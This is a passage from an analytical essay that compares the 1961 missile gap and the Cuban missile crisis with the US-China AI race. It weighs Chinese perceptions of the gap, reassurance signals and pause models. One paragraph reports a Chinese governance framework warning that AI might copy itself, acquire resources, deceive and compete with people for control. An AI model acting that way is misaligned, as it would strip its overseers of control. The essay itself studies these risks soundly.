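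Even so, the agencies' estimate that June was still 50 to 100 missiles, according to the military writer John D. Gresham, who adds that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet who spied for the West, supplied some of the information behind the lower figure that followed. In the September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the agencies said they thought the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and push ahead with a smaller model. The agencies admitted that they had good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest deployment areas, so their upper figure of 25 allowed for sites they might have missed. Later accounts put the true number of combat launchers at about four.

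In October 1961, the United States had several dozen ICBMs and at least five submarines with 16 Polaris missiles each. But the agencies counted 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could fly 700 or 1,100 nautical miles. Most were aimed at Western Europe.

### Why Washington spoke

Gilpatric spoke to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds, according to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to take "the Kremlin boasts" at face value, according to Real Time 1960s' *Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*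 (1961).

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy had read the speech in advance, the national security adviser had drafted parts of it and the secretary of state had made changes. He said Washington wanted to convince Moscow that it was ready for any threat to Berlin. It also wanted its NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces, which they would do more readily if they trusted the American nuclear force. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, American officials also showed the allies photographs, knowing that Soviet intelligence would almost certainly hear of it.

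Khrushchev must have learned little about his own missiles from the speech, but he learned that the Americans had counted them and were willing to say so. He also learned that the gap would grow, because Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for the new Minuteman missile. Khrushchev had relied on the boasts to get through the years until the new Soviet missile was ready, and after 21 October they no longer worked.

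### Denial and a very large bomb

The Soviet Communist Party was holding a congress in Moscow when Gilpatric spoke, and its organisers moved Malinovsky's speech forward to 23 October so that he could reply. "The threat does not frighten us!" he told the delegates. He also said that Soviet scientists had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight, another boast that satellites would find hard to check. According to the CIA, Khrushchev had first made that claim in September, though a year earlier Soviet leaders had said that no such defence existed. In November 1963 a Soviet general was still rejecting American claims of superiority, the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Russia Rejects U.S. Arms Lead*.

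On 30 October 1961 a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton bomb over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing on 1 September, and Khrushchev had announced the bomb to the congress on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric's speech, so it was not a response to him. If anything, the Soviet tests and announcement influenced the speech. The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes and had little military use. American officials drafted a presidential statement assuring the public that the country had kept its military lead despite the tests, and Smith (1961) circulated it at the start of November in *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council*.

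### New missiles at home

The lasting remedy was the smaller ICBM, which Soviet engineers were already rushing to finish well before Gilpatric's speech. On 24 October 1960, under pressure to fly a prototype before the anniversary of the revolution, they were repairing it fully fuelled on its launch pad when it exploded. The explosion killed dozens of people, including the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. The accident is a better example than the American missile build-up of the carelessness that the race models predict.

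The new missile began to enter service late in 1961, but the American agencies did not expect large numbers until the second half of 1962. In January 1962 the CIA official Maury judged in *Memorandum for the Record* that Moscow would not be ready for a military showdown until the programme was substantially complete. So for about a year Khrushchev could no longer bluff convincingly and did not yet have enough missiles to make bluffing unnecessary.

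### Missiles in Cuba

On 21 May 1962 Khrushchev proposed to the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling body, that the Soviet Union station nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), the plan was to make a defence treaty with Fidel Castro, move the missiles in secret and then announce them. The note-taker wrote that this would be "an offensive policy".

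Three days later, Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962) proposed in *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* sending 40 launchers, 60 missiles, 60 nuclear warheads and about 44,000 troops. Twenty-four of the launchers were for the R-12, which had a range of about 1,100 nautical miles, and 16 were for the longer-range R-14. The Presidium approved the plan unanimously, subject to Castro's agreement.

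Putting missiles in Cuba was a cheap way to narrow the gap with the United States. The Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles that could reach Europe but, by most accounts, only a few dozen that could reach America. An R-12 that could hit Paris from Ukraine could hit Washington from Cuba. Forty launchers there would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to strike the United States, which by then had 224 ICBMs, according to Defense Media Network.

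The missile deployment in Cuba was also badly prepared. *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), which draws on documents the Russian defence ministry released in 2022, calls it a poorly thought-through gamble. The commander of the Soviet missile forces visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who surveyed the sites in July found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart, but this apparently never reached Khrushchev. Fuses failed and equipment corroded in the tropical climate, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*.

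An American U-2 photographed the launch sites in October 1962. Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade on 22 October, a year and a day after Gilpatric's speech. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), Kennedy privately put the odds of war at between one in three and even. On 28 October the Presidium agreed to dismantle the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

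### The climb to parity

After the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. In January 1963 Khrushchev claimed that he had withdrawn 40 rockets from Cuba but set up 80, "probably even 120", elsewhere, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Talks Tough* (1963). This was a smaller boast than his earlier ones, and about the size of the force that American analysts had forecast for that year.

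By 1 October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 missile launchers on submarines, according to an American intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault. The United States had 1,054 and 656 respectively, but it also had more bombers and had begun to put several warheads on each missile, so the two forces were roughly equal. That May the two governments had agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of ICBM launchers.

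The Soviet Union caught up partly because the United States stopped adding missiles. The Air Force had asked for several thousand Minutemen, then 2,000, but McNamara and Gilpatric held the number to 1,000. American intelligence agencies believed in 1961, before Gilpatric's speech and the Cuban missile crisis, that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as they could get them. The humiliation in Cuba probably made it easier to pay for a build-up that Soviet leaders already wanted.

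### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

Historians have long argued about why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Two days after agreeing to withdraw them, he told visiting Czechoslovak leaders that "our main aim was to save Cuba" and that the missiles there had little military importance, since the Soviet Union could hit the United States from elsewhere, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). Having just given up the missiles, he had reason to describe his aim as one he had achieved.

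But Khrushchev had no such reason to shape the notes of 21 May, which open with the question of how to help Cuba "remain firm". His fear of an invasion also had some basis. The United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and then begun a covert campaign against Castro called Operation Mongoose. According to the National Security Archive, many American scholars took the threat of invasion more seriously after the files on Mongoose began to come out in 1989. Kennedy later told Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, that the United States had not threatened to invade in the spring or summer of 1962.

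Defending Cuba doesn't explain the choice of weapons very well. The plan included anti-aircraft missiles, coastal defences and four regiments of infantry with tanks, and in September Khrushchev added short-range nuclear rockets. Those forces and a defence treaty would already have made an invasion extremely dangerous. In orders of 8 September, Malinovsky and Zakharov called the long-range missiles the backbone of the defence of both the Soviet Union and Cuba. Khrushchev remarked even to the Czechoslovaks that the missiles had made the Americans understand, perhaps for the first time, that Soviet weapons were at least as strong as theirs. *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* (Zubok, 1995) quotes a Cuban leader who thought Moscow had wanted to achieve parity cheaply. Khrushchev's memoirs give both the defence of Cuba and the strategic balance as motives.

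The third explanation, that Khrushchev wanted leverage over Berlin, has the weakest evidence. Gilpatric recalls in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he thought at the time the missiles changed the strategic balance little but would greatly complicate American policy in NATO and Berlin. The Presidium's agenda for 22 and 23 October, in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No. 60* (2022), treats Cuba and Berlin as one item. But Kennedy was about to speak by then, and Soviet leaders would have discussed Berlin whether or not it had been part of the plan. Khrushchev also told the Czechoslovaks that he had talked about Berlin that autumn to draw attention away from Cuba.

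Radchenko and Zubok emphasise Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that Kennedy would overthrow Castro and humiliate Moscow. Their account seems right, and it is compatible with the missile balance also mattering. Fear for Castro explains why Khrushchev acted in Cuba, and missile inferiority helps explain why he sent missiles that could reach New York instead of relying on troops.

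### How far the speech was a cause

Gilpatric's speech can hardly have caused the new ICBM, which Soviet engineers had been developing since about 1958, or the giant bomb. The Soviet Union was already displaying its forces and signalling its readiness to use them in early September 1961, according to the acting CIA director's *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*. Only Malinovsky's reply of 23 October was certainly a response to the speech.

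The speech's role in the Cuban deployment is harder to judge. The Soviet notes and plans from May 1962 do not mention it, and Khrushchev would have worried about an invasion of Cuba and American missiles in Turkey without it. But while his bluff about Soviet missile strength held, he did not need a quick substitute for ICBMs. Afterwards he needed one until the new ICBMs arrived. Gilpatric's speech probably contributed by making a gamble on missiles in Cuba more attractive, though nobody can show that Khrushchev would have kept them at home without it.

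What the Soviet Union did is better established than why it did it. Within a year of its missile inferiority becoming public, it had denied the inferiority, continued a costly programme to end it, and secretly tried a faster way to catch up that nearly led to war. It then backed down and kept building missiles for a decade. Anyone who looked only at the winter of 1961 would have seen bluster and concluded that the exposure had done no harm.

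### Where the comparison with AI fails

Analysts can count missiles. Khrushchev knew how many he had, and after the Corona satellite photographs Kennedy did too, so the two governments had little to dispute in private. A gap in AI is much easier to dispute, so a trailing state can deceive itself as well as others. But if its companies release their model weights, rivals can test them, and the state would find it harder to repeat Khrushchev's four-year bluff.

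Nuclear weapons also made inferiority bearable. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovaks that no first strike could knock out an opponent, because some missiles in the ground and on submarines would survive. Kennedy had several times as many missiles as Khrushchev and still made concessions to avoid a war. A small AI capability doesn't offer this security, though China's nuclear arsenal does for now.

The missile gap was also a gap in numbers. Soviet engineers had already built the first ICBM, so they needed time, factories and money to match an American force that stopped growing in 1967. China, by contrast, is chasing an AI leader that shows little sign of stopping for long. The chip gap is more like the missile gap because analysts can roughly count chips, but Chinese engineers still have to learn how to make the most advanced ones.

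Moscow's most dangerous year came after its bluff about missile strength had failed and before its new missiles were ready. The equivalent period for China would be the years before it can make advanced chips in large quantities.

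## Do China's leaders believe they are behind, and how much do they think it matters?

Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, so Gilpatric's 1961 speech on American nuclear superiority embarrassed him but taught him little. Xi Jinping has only conflicting estimates of the AI gap, and he may disagree with Washington about how much staying behind would harm China. A state that doubts the gap, or thinks it unimportant, has no reason to take desperate steps.

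The inequality for a preventive attack, π × q × L > c, illustrates how much the stakes matter. Suppose China's leaders were 80 percent sure that the United States would come to dominate AI, and certain that an attack would prevent it. If they thought American dominance meant losing everything, L would be 100 and the gain from attacking would be 80, well above the cost of 30 assumed earlier for a missile strike. If they thought it meant losing export markets and some influence, L might be 20 and the gain only 16. A missile strike would then not be worthwhile, even if they accepted every American test result, but covert sabotage, at an assumed cost of 2, still would be. Lower stakes also weaken the case for a crash programme, because they reduce the yearly value of catching up.

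### What Chinese engineers and officials say about the gap

People who build Chinese models mostly say they are behind. In September 2026, researchers at leading Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that they trailed American labs by months or more, although several Chinese models had climbed the global rankings (Mint, 2026). eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes a panel on which one speaker thought American companies probably had more advanced systems in-house, as well as far more compute and capital. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic.

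These admissions are fairly credible because they do nothing to attract customers. But a developer who blames a shortage of chips is also asking officials for more chips.

Other statements suggest that the gap has almost closed. China Daily concedes an American lead but makes it look small, with estimates of 3 percent and of two to three months. In June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos alarmed governments with its ability to find security flaws. In August Z.ai announced that it had matched Mythos, but this is the company's own claim. Only a month earlier, the British and American testing institutes had found another strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind the best American models at hacking.

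Officials rarely discuss the gap directly. The nearest thing to an admission came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an article of 13 September 2026, he complained that "certain countries" were using their advantages in basic theory, model architecture and computing power to keep technology from others, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. He then called for more research on chips, development frameworks and software. Chen conceded more than he needed to, because American export controls could explain a Chinese weakness in computing power but not one in theory or model design.

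Some of the Chinese government's actions suggest that it thinks the gap in models is small. Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would be odd if they thought those models were second-rate. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. She thinks they take it more seriously now because the models are approaching the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies is less sure why officials want restrictions, and suggests that they may mainly fear leaks of technology and know-how, which would still imply that they think China has something worth protecting.

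China's leaders probably accept that they are slightly behind in models and far behind in chips. Nothing public shows whether they believe the gap in models is two months or eight.

### What Xi and Chen say is at stake

Xi gave his fullest public account of AI at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of economic growth that was moving from the digital world into the physical one. He did not mention AGI or a race, and he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint read as a criticism of the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

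Xi also said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should keep improving their measures against loss of control. Arcesati says this is the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control of AI specifically. She doubts that he means quite what Western safety researchers mean, because an essay in the party's leading theory journal the day before had defined human control broadly enough to include preserving human judgement.

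The speech is weak evidence that Xi sees AI only as an economic tool. He was launching an international organisation in front of foreign leaders, where talk of beating the Americans would have been out of place. Officials' writing for a Chinese audience is more revealing. Cowhig (2026) translates the opening of Chen's September article, which summarises Xi's instructions on AI. In Chen's summary, Xi calls AI a strategic industry and tells officials to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology and put applications first. Even there, the goal is a leap in China's overall AI capability, with no mention of an end point.

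In the rest of his article, Chen called AI the main battleground of global technological competition and listed six risks, beginning with foreign forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to undermine party rule. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to critical infrastructure, and wrote that AI had gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one in the US-Israeli war with Iran. He did not mention existential risk or a slowdown, as The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* points out.

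Chen's emphasis seems to have changed over the year. In September 2025, in the same magazine, he described the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity as other countries' efforts to suppress its industry and block its international cooperation (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). In April 2026 he listed great-power technology competition among six threats to China, along with separatism and terrorism (Trivium China, 2026, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*). That year he also raised the worry that other countries would use AI to attack China, and by September he was naming individual American models.

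A security minister's job is to find threats, so Chen's article may overstate how worried the rest of the leadership is. But he was not the only one worried about hacking. The conference chair's July statement, printed in People's Daily, called advances in frontier AI a potential threat to finance, power, communications and transport, and asked leading companies to add guardrails to their models.

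Chinese officials also consider more extreme possibilities in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's internet regulator updates every year. In the 2025 version, the regulator wrote that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and end up competing with people for control. According to Mint, the regulator added in its 14 September 2026 update that AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive.

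Officials who write this take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, but the danger they describe threatens everybody, including the country that builds the system. American advocates of racing usually also fear that a rival will build such a system, keep control of it and dominate the world. A government that fears only losing control of AI has reason to be careful but no particular reason to hurry.

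### Does Beijing expect a winner?

Many analysts think AGI is not a priority for China's leaders. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). The Wire China argues that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that top leaders have never made AGI a national target. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that most delegates to the 2025 annual meetings of China's parliament and its advisory body saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, though some had called for an AGI moonshot a year earlier.

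*生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026) reports that Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared the AI competition to a marathon with a blurred finish line at a conference in January 2026. He expected the winner to be the country that spread AI through its economy most efficiently, whoever made the breakthroughs. Someone who believes this can admit to being eight months behind without much worry.

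Many senior Chinese scientists also doubt that large language models are the best route to AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a "chorus" of them, though CSET's reading of the scientific literature also supports China's claim to be working towards AGI. These scientists can therefore take AGI very seriously without worrying much about the American lead in language models.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees with analysts who play down AGI, arguing that party leaders have always wanted both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and see each as helping the other. In its account, adoption brings growth and legitimacy now, while breakthroughs might one day give China a general intelligence of its own. Its evidence includes a Politburo session on AI that Xi led in 2018, local AGI initiatives in Beijing and elsewhere from 2020,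 and the AI Plus plan of August 2025, which it says ties AGI-linked targets to national modernisation.

This reading is right that Chinese leaders want self-reliance at every layer of the technology, including the most advanced. It is weaker on AGI because it relies on the party's phrase "new generation AI", which officials coined in 2017 and which covers much besides general intelligence. Such a broad phrase could appear in every plan even if nobody in the Politburo expected AGI soon. The phrase also doesn't show whether leaders think second place would be a disaster. A leader could want a sovereign AGI, as France wanted its own nuclear bomb, without thinking that one country would win everything.

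CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a middle position. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. It also argues that AGI probably would not bring dominance automatically, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. If Chinese officials reason the same way, L in the inequality is well below 100.

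Much of the evidence that Beijing is relaxed about AGI predates Anthropic's release of Mythos. Wu spoke in January 2026, and the delegates met the year before. Beijing responded to the release with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, according to Mint. In July Tang told Z.ai's staff that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves, an effort he named the "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including work on understanding how AI systems make decisions.

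Mythos clearly made Chinese officials see more at stake in hacking, but it is much less clear that it convinced them they are in a winner-take-all race. Pushing companies to match a known tool that threatens power grids is an ordinary response to a new weapon. Tang's project is closer to a bid for AGI, but it belongs to a company, and Mint found that China's engineers and regulators did not think they had yet built anything like a nuclear weapon.

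Being behind may delay the belief that the stakes are high. Zilan Qian, the GovAI researcher, told the Wall Street Journal that people in American labs may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs because American progress is faster and nearer the frontier. If so, Chinese researchers will encounter the systems that frighten Americans some months after the Americans do. Their calm in September 2026 might be a considered judgement, or they might not yet have used the models that would change their minds.

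### What budgets can and can't settle

Spending is usually better evidence of what leaders believe than speeches. Beijing's AI money goes mainly into chips and industrial uses, which fits a government that worries about dependence and wants growth. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and that total American spending on AI computing might pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. If China's leaders expected a decisive winner within a few years, they would probably spend on a similar scale.

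The chip shortage would limit a government desperate to win as much as one that didn't care, so the size of the budget is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. Funding chip factories is also what a frightened but patient government would do first.

Outsiders have little access to what the leaders say in private. Arcesati notes that before Shanghai, Xi had given his richest speeches on AI at closed Politburo study sessions, and the public saw only summaries. Nobody outside knows whether the Ministry of State Security has its own estimate of the gap, or whether engineers' doubts reach the leaders through companies and ministries. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study, argued that the United States and its allies could not gather detailed enough information on Chinese AI research to make rational decisions. Chinese labs now publish a great deal, but their papers do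 not show what the Politburo thinks of the research.

Khrushchev's boasts are a reason not to take public statements at face value. Chinese officials have reason to exaggerate their position to sell models abroad, and also to play it down to justify spending on chips.

### Americans who feel they are losing

The leading state can misread its position too. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (June 2026) played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying China was second and "trailing substantially", and of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

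Qian argues that Americans keep feeling they are losing although measurements consistently put them ahead. She calls the beliefs behind this feeling the "but China" bundle. Some are about AI's inputs, such as talent, electricity and data, and others are about its outputs, such as sales, open-weight models and adoption. Together, they let people dismiss any benchmark that shows an American lead.

Qian replies to the points about talent and data with figures. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and Chinese platforms block outside crawlers, so Chinese and American labs train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Raw text also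 matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that the work done on a model after its initial training will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5 percent in early 2024.

RAND described a similar mistake in 2025. Americans reacted to DeepSeek because it had narrowed the gap on leaderboards, and paid less attention to their much larger advantage in compute.

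Not all of the American worry is misperception. Bessent and Burgum do not contradict each other, since a country that is ahead can still fear losing. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage could accept all of Qian's figures and still find a lead of six or eight months frighteningly small. She acknowledges this, saying that the question is also how far ahead the United States ought to be. When she asked people in Washington how far would be enough, none had a clear answer. Without one, no measurement can reassure them, and the demand to get further ahead first can block any slowdown indefinitely.

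Chinese commentators interpret this American anxiety as a wish to dominate. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and continued chip controls to preserve the democracies' lead. Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script" for containing China, according to UDN's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*. An article in China-US Focus describes American AI policy as a strategy of technological leadership that has continued through several administrations. A commentary from Fudan University traces American restrictions back to actions against single firms such as Huawei. The American fear of losing looks to Beijing like a continuation of this policy, so Chinese readers have little reason to take it as a sign that China is doing well.

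### How Beijing would receive a bad test result

Beijing would probably publicly deny a result from Washington, whatever its quality. Chen listed monopolising industry standards among the ways leading countries hold others back, and officials could easily describe an American evaluation that way. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with an adversary, not a shared mission, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. He read Chen's article as a red line for the AI safety talks that American and Chinese officials were due to hold before Trump and Xi met later that month.

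How much of the gap officials accept in private would depend partly on who gains from the bad news. A ministry that runs the chip programme can use proof of a gap to ask for money, while a company that has told the government it has matched Mythos would not want that claim tested. A gap in chips is also easier to admit than a gap in skill, because officials can blame it on American export controls. Beijing could therefore accept the figures on compute, dismiss those on models, and conclude that chips are the only problem.

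The reaction to Mythos suggests that officials accept bad news fastest when ignoring it would be dangerous. Chinese officials were alarmed by the model's abilities even though they could hardly have tested them, since Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Their alarm was sensible, because wrongly dismissing reports of a powerful hacking tool might have left their power grid open to attack, while wrongly believing them would only have meant some extra security work. Dismissing a low score on a general index carries no such immediate danger. Results from hacking or weapons tests would therefore be the most persuasive way for a leading state to show a trailing state that it is behind, but they are also the results most likely to make the trailing state feel threatened.

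## Can the leader's own conduct change the response?

How a trailing state reacts to proof that it is behind also depends on what the leader offers, promises or withholds. The leader can pay its rival not to race, promise not to abuse its advantage, try to extend its lead, make itself harder to hurt, or propose that both sides stop.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

In most of the race models, the loser's payoff is fixed, so the leader cannot make second place more attractive. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), allows the leader to do this. Two states make AI discoveries in the same order, with the leader some discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can fund research, which may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery at the frontier has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends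 the race. In every later period, the winner gains and the loser incurs a loss.

Under the pact, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently. As long as the pact holds, the leader is certain to finish first, and the trailing state gets a growing stock of tested technology for free. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

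In the main example, the pact works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. With the example's settings, the trailing state would win an open race about 35 percent of the time from one discovery behind, 24 percent from two and 17 percent from three. The trailing state won't give up a 35 percent chance to join the pact, and when its chance is only 17 percent, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

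Higher stakes can help bring about a pact. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the trailing state would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader had too little to fear to offer it. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact.

Paying the trailing state in money often fails where sharing discoveries works. If the trailing state takes the money and does no research, the gap widens until it would no longer benefit from racing, and the leader can then stop paying. The trailing state expects this and would start racing just before that point, so the leader has no reason to pay in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the leader has no reason to pay at all. Shared discoveries keep the trailing state close enough to race again, which gives the leader a reason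 to keep its word.

In the model, the pact can hold even if the leader cannot see the trailing state's research, when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious damage. In either case, the trailing state can expect to lose more from secret research than it gains.

Stafford and Trager compare their pact with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with two added articles guaranteeing access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have.

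The treaty supports the pact less strongly than these numbers suggest. Stafford and Trager acknowledge one historian's objection that Washington never committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb. They also cite studies finding that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Security guarantees mattered too. The nuclear powers already had their bombs, so they were not asking other states to drop out of an open race.

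The bargain would be hard to apply to China. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, but Chinese developers already obtain most older American ideas from papers, departing engineers and distillation. They lack chips. Washington could easily offer access to models over the internet, but unlike shared knowledge, that access could be withdrawn once the gap has grown. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

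### Promising not to use the advantage

A leader that won't share its technology can still try to convince its rival that it has nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this. The paper calls what a rival fears "trampling", meaning that the United States would use overwhelming AI to threaten another country's survival.

Such promises face Fearon's commitment problem, which AI makes worse. A penalty for breaking them that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the leading country far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest add that few officials have held this kind of power, so rivals may assume the worst about how the leader's current officials or their successors would use it.

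The signals a leader could send differ in how easily an aggressive leader could fake them.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost paid now | Spending on safeguards | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Cost paid over time | Upkeep owed whatever the leader does | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Tied hands | A public promise that is embarrassing to break | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
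| Recoverable cost | Assets the leader forfeits if it attacks | The loss may be small next to the gains |
| Foreclosure | AI that cannot or will not help to overrun a country | Hard to build and harder to verify |

Spending money does little to prove that a leader is peaceful, because an aggressive leader has even more reason to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. It would spend the money, wait until it was dominant, and then do as it liked. In Patell and Guest's formal model, an aggressive leader keeps a promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. The hardest signals to fake are therefore commitments under which abuse would later be punished or would be impossible.

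Patell and Guest propose near-term measures that are each modest but might add up. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop placing weapons that AI helped to design in its most secret category of weapons programme, which it discloses to only a handful of members of Congress. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Such a law would need careful drafting, because one earlier bill covered only combat that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition.

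Patell and Guest's boldest ideas are much less likely to happen. One is for the United States to keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. The planned American campus in Abu Dhabi would put chips abroad, but its host depends on American technology and would be a poor judge of whether Washington had kept its word. They also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They admit that American officials are not close to considering any of this, and that new rules for AI weapons might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are near.

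Partial reassurance can be useful. Suppose Beijing thought it 80 percent likely that AI could give a decisive advantage, 80 percent likely that the United States would get it, and 80 percent likely that the United States would then use it against China. Together, these give a 51 percent chance of disaster. If a missile strike had a 60 percent chance of preventing a loss of 100, its expected benefit would be 31, just above the loss of 30 that the strike itself was earlier assumed to cause. Lowering only the last belief to 70 percent cuts the benefit to 27, and the strike is no longer worthwhile. Sabotage would cause China a much smaller loss and would still be worthwhile, so promises of restraint are more likely to prevent a war than to stop China from hacking American data centres.

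### Widening the lead

In passages that Qian quotes from his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them if they slowed by more. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", to give democracies breathing room. He had defended export controls on similar grounds after DeepSeek's breakthrough, writing that they kept democratic nations at the front of AI development. His company, Anthropic, likewise describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead in it.

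*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leader could pause before a follower six months behind catches up. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has discovered, which at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore pause for up to a year to do safety research, which in Gan's scenario lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent.

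The way the leader slows down matters as much as the length of its lead. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk, which slows development most near the end, cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent when the follower was left out. When the follower was racing, the same limit raised the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower drew close just as both systems became most dangerous. Gan chose the model's assumptions for illustration rather than estimating them, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages themselves.

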